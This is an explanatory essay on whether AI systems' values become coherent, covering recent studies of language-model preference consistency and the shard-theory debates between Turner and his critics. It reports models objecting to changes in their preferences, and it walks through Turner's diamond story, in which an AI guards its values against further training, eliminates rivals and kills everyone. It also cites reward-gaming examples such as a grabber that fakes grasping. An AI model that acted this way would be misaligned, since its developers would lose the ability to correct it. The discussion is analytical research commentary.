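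Larger models were more consistent. The largest had circular preferences in less than 1% of sampled triples, compared with the 25% expected from coin-flipping. The fitted utilities also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

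Newer models give similar results on this kind of test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, across seven models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores, where 1 means no circular preferences, from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models.

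These tests provide little evidence about strong incompleteness. A model that must answer "A" or "B" can't choose to keep what it has, so a standoff like John and David's can't appear. The tests also present every choice in much the same setting, so a model could have many shards that are active in different situations and still answer consistently.

There is some evidence against a single ranking even within questionnaires. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around one ranking couldn't explain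 how often such cycles occurred, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. That sounds a lot like shards, but a mixture of rankings can't by itself be a sign of competing values. The same method found the equivalent of nearly five rankings when a small model, OLMo 3 7B, judged which of two cities had more people, a question that has nothing to do with values. The number also varied widely between models. On the car dilemmas, it was almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, while a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B.

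Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged Mazeika and colleagues more directly. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose a statement at least as often when it becomes more desirable. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test, although the models picked the more desirable of two versions 97.3% of the time when they saw both together. Larger models did not reliably do better. With reasoning turned off, the pass rate was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4.

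The test counts a single small dip in seven steps as a failure, yet a model that ignored the improvements completely would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices barely changed as the statements improved. The results undermine the claim that consistency simply grows with size, but a high score isn't good evidence of well-ordered values.

### Thinking longer

Letting the models reason before answering raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points for the three GPT-5.4 models. The gains were small for Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Reasoning also made a clear upward trend less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may have come from flatter responses.

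Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the consistency of mistakes rather than preferences. They gave models the same tasks many times and measured how much of the error was random and how much was a steady bias towards a particular wrong answer. The random share was larger on questions where models reasoned for longer, and also in longer attempts at the same question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share in most cases, so extra thinking time may help even though long reasoning is often a sign of trouble.

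Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they learned the objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. This is some evidence that having one clear objective doesn't guarantee consistent behavior, though these networks were copying an optimizer rather than reflecting on their own goals.

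None of these experiments showed a model its own conflicting choices and let it change how it decides, which would test reflection more closely. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had reversed, and larger models tended to object more to losing a strong preference. If capable models acted on that attitude, they would be reluctant to let reflection replace what they care about, but the models in the study only rated descriptions of a change.

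## Turner: a more consistent agent can keep what it cares about

An agent that is thinking about changing its values has to judge the change by the values it already has. Turner therefore expects a reflective agent to turn down any change that it can see would harm the things it cares about, including changes that would make it more consistent. The argument draws on three claims from the November 2022 essay that contains the candy example:

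- Values can work well without being perfect.
- Values steer an agent's search for plans, and are not what the search tries to maximize.
- Reflective agents try to avoid plans that would fool their own values.

### Imperfect values

Turner compares two students. One cares slightly more about grades and practises test-taking tricks before a physics exam. The other cares slightly more about learning and forgets a few quizzes because they read too many physics books. Neither way of valuing school is the one correct way, yet both students will probably get good grades and learn a lot.

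Turner often heard the reply that small flaws in an AI system's values will still lead to Goodharting once the system is powerful enough. He thinks this is true of a system that looks for whatever plan gets the highest score from some evaluation procedure. A powerful search will find plans that the procedure overrates, so to avoid this the procedure would have to be accurate for every plan the system could think of. But a person's candy-shard is part of the process that searches for plans, and the person isn't searching for whatever would make the shard fire hardest.

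To illustrate the difference, Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her son cares about. One version of him, the value-child, cares about working hard and behaving well, while the other, the evaluation-child, cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well.

The cleverer the evaluation-child gets, the more plans he can find that his mother would overrate. If she overrates any plan that involves an attractive gym teacher, he can exploit that. He would keep working only if the plan she rated highest, out of all the plans he could ever think of, was one in which he really works hard. The value-child gains nothing from her mistakes, because a plan that merely impresses her doesn't get any work done.

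The example shows how an agent with a suitable value would behave. It doesn't show that training would produce such a value, and Turner doesn't claim that it does. Charles Foster, who commented on the essay before publication, pointed out that a value an AI system learns in one context may not be active in another where people need it.

### Plans that would fool the agent

The value-child also has to compare plans and will sometimes misjudge them. Anyone who picks the option that looks best will tend to pick one that looks better than it is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The effect grows with the number of options, but Turner thinks it is usually mild. A researcher choosing between three projects might pass over the best one because they were grumpy when they considered it, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

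A much worse case is an AI system that wants diamonds and thinks through a plan that involves simulating a hostile superintelligence. The simulated mind might persuade the system that the plan will produce a huge number of diamonds. Turner argues that a reflective system wouldn't think the plan through. It can predict, without working out the details, that simulating such a mind leads to few diamonds and that improving its manufacturing methods leads to more, so it works on those methods instead.

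This requires the system to spot a misleading plan before thinking it through, and Turner hadn't worked out how it would do that. An appendix to the essay gives preliminary code for an agent that starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes at a time, and adopts one if its diamond-shard rates the predicted result more highly. The code has no separate step for deciding which changes are too dangerous to rate. Turner said the code left a lot out. In a comment elsewhere, Turner admitted having no general rule for which plans an agent would decline to examine, but said the problem seemed tractable.

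It is also unclear what counts as a mistake if an agent has no standard beyond its shards. Vivek Hebbar, who had discussed these ideas with Turner, suggested that an agent might be loyal to an ideal utility function that its everyday judgments only approximate. The agent could then expect some plans to look good but turn out badly by the ideal standard. Turner thought the shards were enough for an agent to avoid such plans. For example, someone who values time with friends can predict that tricking themselves into feeling sociable would leave them daydreaming alone, and they reject the plan because they want to see their friends.

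A commenter asked how avoiding such tricks differs from refusing to think hard. For example, someone who wants to help people might predict that years of philosophy would leave them devoted to a strange cause and helping nobody. The commenter wondered whether some effective altruists had already argued themselves out of doing things they once thought were helpful. Turner replied that they might have extended their concern from neighbors to strangers in a way their old values would approve of, or that social pressure might have turned them into people who now approve of the change. Turner was confident that thinking for a long time differs from searching for ways to deceive oneself, but this doesn't explain how an agent could tell which of the two had changed its mind.

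The November essay says little about which shards would influence an agent's reflection. Turner listed a shard's reflectivity among the things that determine whether a value lasts, but called it complicated and uncertain and left it for later.

### The values handshake

Earlier that autumn, Turner had sketched how reflection might go. His *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) is a speculative story about using simple training methods to build an AI system that makes lots of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values, which are much more complicated. The system doesn't have to make as many diamonds as possible, and whether it kills everyone doesn't matter for the story.

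The system first learns about the world from large amounts of data and by imitating people. Its developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and other objects, which builds a diamond-shard. Next they give it harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, each with a diamond at the end. They also offer it gambles, rewarding it for choosing a 50% chance of five diamonds, worth 2.5 on average, and penalizing it for choosing two certain diamonds. This makes it pursue diamonds more aggressively.

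Other shards form along the way, including ones for gaining power, winning games and, weakly, pleasing people. The system also learns to predict when each of its shards will be active. Turner compares it to a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. If this person forgot that the bag would trigger the desire, they would wrongly expect to walk past it and leave the house without eating any.

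Once the system understands its own training, it can see that further training might make it care less about diamonds, so it takes precautions. For example, it might test changes on a copy of itself, or set up a check that restores an earlier version if its values shift.

The system's shards still interfere with each other. It might go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire a hundred diamonds elsewhere, when it could have acquired the hundred first and come back to look afterwards. A more consistent policy would serve both concerns better, so the system adopts one. Turner calls this a values handshake. The result is a stable utility function that is active in every situation and covers the things its main shards care about, such as diamonds acquired, time spent looking at diamonds, power and victories in games.

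So in Turner's own account, the system ends up with a single utility function and still cares about the things it cared about before. As with John and David's pizza contract, the parties accept the deal because they expect to gain from it. But Turner specifies that the deal is among the shards active at the time, so a concern that arises only in rare situations could be left out, unless the system's other values give it a reason to include it.

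Turner listed several open problems. One is how to stop other shards from removing the diamond-shard. Another is what happens when the system's picture of itself changes. A system that believes it is a robot can want to be near diamonds, but that wish may no longer have a clear meaning once the system learns it is a program spread across a server farm.

### Fake diamonds and bacteria

In the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Wentworth said most of the pieces were basically right but argued that the proposal had a fatal flaw. People make mistakes in deciding what to reward, so a shard that fits the actual rewards, mistakes included, would gain more strength than the diamond-shard and could end up in control.

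Pope answered that learning systems find it very hard to infer the hidden source of their rewards, and that even neuroscientists don't usually end up pursuing activity in their own reward circuitry. Wentworth partly accepted this, but said the system would only have to pick up simple patterns in people's mistakes. His example was an AI system that learned from human feedback to hold a grabber in front of a ball, so that it appeared to be grabbing the ball.

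Turner asked what would go wrong if the developers rewarded the system 99% of the time for cut gems and only 90% of the time for uncut ones, and suggested that it would presumably just like cut gems a bit more. Wentworth agreed that failing to reward good behavior is usually harmless, but said the dangerous mistake is to reward something people don't want, such as approaching a convincing fake. He argued that this strengthens a shard for things that look like diamonds, which then wins when it conflicts with the shard for real ones. Turner replied that the system would value both, and that many other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in video games, would do little to strengthen the shard that accepts fakes. The exchange left Turner a little more worried about such mistakes.

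Pope had also expected the system to end up with both shards, along with many others based on slightly different ideas of what a diamond is. Wentworth argued that a mixture of shards doesn't guarantee a mixture of behavior, because a group of shards with similar flaws could have enough influence to control the system. He first suggested that shards gain influence exponentially as they fit the rewards better. When Turner questioned this, Wentworth said the exponential wasn't essential, since long and varied training or winner-take-all competition between shards could have the same effect. He also doubted that values survive the loss of a part as easily as Turner thought, citing AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that removing boredom alone from human values would lead to a dystopia.

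Turner welcomed many shards because of an intuition that the more interests take part in a bargain, the more likely some of them are to match what people want. Turner expected each shard the agent endorsed to influence the final values roughly in proportion to its strength. Turner would also much rather have a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe than a 20% chance of all of it.

Wentworth had also argued that if every shard is imperfect, some actions could probably Goodhart all of them at once, because conditions that make one shard fail are likely to make similar shards fail too. Turner answered with a deliberately strange example in which the system's circuit for recognizing diamonds has a fault that makes it react strongly to plans for growing diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. If the system worked through such a plan, it would wrongly favor the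 plan. But it can predict in the abstract, without triggering the fault, that the plan won't lead to diamonds, so it never pursues the plan.

That is a good answer for flaws the system can recognize. The fake diamonds are a harder case, because a system that values anything that looks like a diamond isn't making a mistake by its own standards when it produces fakes. Turner drew a similar distinction in the November essay, arguing that a child who likes mocha isn't exploiting an error in the values of a parent who likes latte. A reflective system might therefore preserve its values and still not want what its developers intended.

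Another commenter thought the outcome depends on the order of events. If the system already wants to keep valuing diamonds when it discovers the mistakes in its rewards, it can choose not to exploit them, and its values won't change. Someone defending Wentworth's objection called this argument valid, but expected a system to discover the mistakes long before it could control its own training in this way. Others in the thread expected the reverse, and nobody cited an experiment that could settle the question.

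### Strong values that might not last

Soares replied to the diamond story in October 2022, arguing that even if training produced a diamond-shard, what happened to it would depend heavily on how the system resolved its internal conflicts. Most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one after another, but people can still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they could become more consistent either by caring more about people who aren't in front of them or by deciding that the people in front of them matter no more than distant ones.

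A value that is strong before reflection may not survive it. Soares imagines someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels faintly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but the person might still give up the enjoyment after reflecting.

Turner replied that a value's strength is some evidence that it will last, despite clear exceptions. The love of mockery is vulnerable because it directly conflicts with other powerful values, such as kindness and empathy. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete only for materials and energy, so an agent can divide them between the two, perhaps using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. Turner still called the worry legitimate and wanted more serious work on it, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

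Soares also expected the system's mixture of values to favor filling the universe with something that isn't diamond. Turner thought a strong diamond-shard would prevent this, since the system could foresee that adopting such a goal would lead to fewer diamonds. His argument assumes that the diamond-shard still has a lot of influence when the system chooses its utility function, and Soares doubted that the system would have a diamond-shard at all.

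One commenter under Soares's post expected the final values to come mostly from the few shards closest to the planning process that first reflects on the agent's values. A shard for seeking power or doing science would have an advantage over an urge to eat ice cream whenever it is in sight, because the agent would plan around the urge rather than build it into its utility function. If the commenter is right, the handshake between shards would be much less inclusive than Turner's proportional shares suggest, and the power-seeking shard in the diamond story would be well placed to dominate it.

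### Utility as a yardstick

Turner stated his view on consistency more directly in comments on *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), an essay about why researchers shouldn't read too much into suggestive technical names. He accepted that AI systems could come to plan autonomously over long periods, but not that they would have the internal structure described in older alignment theory, such as a single goal that they maximize everywhere.

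Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, thought that a mature, reflective intelligence would probably resemble a goal-directed optimizer, because no other known kind of motivation comes close to being stable under reflection. Dai asked whether shards wouldn't eventually compromise on a utility function, or one coalition overpower the rest.

Turner agreed that many kinds of shard-based minds will "equilibrate into EU optimizers", meaning expected utility maximizers, but called this "a somewhat mild statement". Suppose someone cares about dogs and diamonds, and keeps daydreaming about dogs at work. They end up with fewer diamonds and less chance to care for dogs, so daydreaming is a dominated strategy by the standards of both the dog shard and the diamond shard. Given enough time and the ability to change itself, an agent like this would stop daydreaming at work.

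The agent wouldn't accept just any utility function that made it consistent. Maximizing some functions would fill half the universe with tiny doglike squiggles and the other half with diamondlike ones. An agent that foresaw this would reject those functions because it doesn't want that outcome. Turner thinks of utility as a yardstick for making decisions, and wrote that "Utility was made by the agent, for the agent". The agent would work out its function as a rule of thumb for situations it expects to meet, and wouldn't spend much effort on bizarre ones.

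The same test would rule out many of the mergers that Ruthenis predicts. An agent that loves its dogs would reject a broader goal if it saw that pursuing the goal would mean giving them up. But the test works only if the agent foresees the result and its existing shards control the choice. Ruthenis expects the planner's interpretation of the shards to have more power than the shards, and Turner's example doesn't show otherwise.

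Dai asked why the agent wouldn't go further and explicitly maximize a utility function that represents both concerns. It could then be sure that its shards would never interfere with each other, even in situations it hadn't foreseen, and it could merge more easily with similar agents. Dai agreed that the function should seem acceptable to the shards that choose it, but worried that they might choose badly, that the function might suit the AI system but not people, and that competition might force the system to change before it was ready. Turner did not answer in the thread.

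Turner's earlier writing gives partial answers at best. The system in the diamond story guards against bad choices by testing changes on copies of itself, which would help only a system that already understands its own mind well. Dai's concern about people comes true in the story, where the system keeps its love of diamonds and kills everyone. The system also gets rid of its rivals before settling its values, so it can take as long as it likes. A system that still had rivals might have to settle for a hasty compromise, or lose out to a simpler maximizer that didn't stop to reflect.
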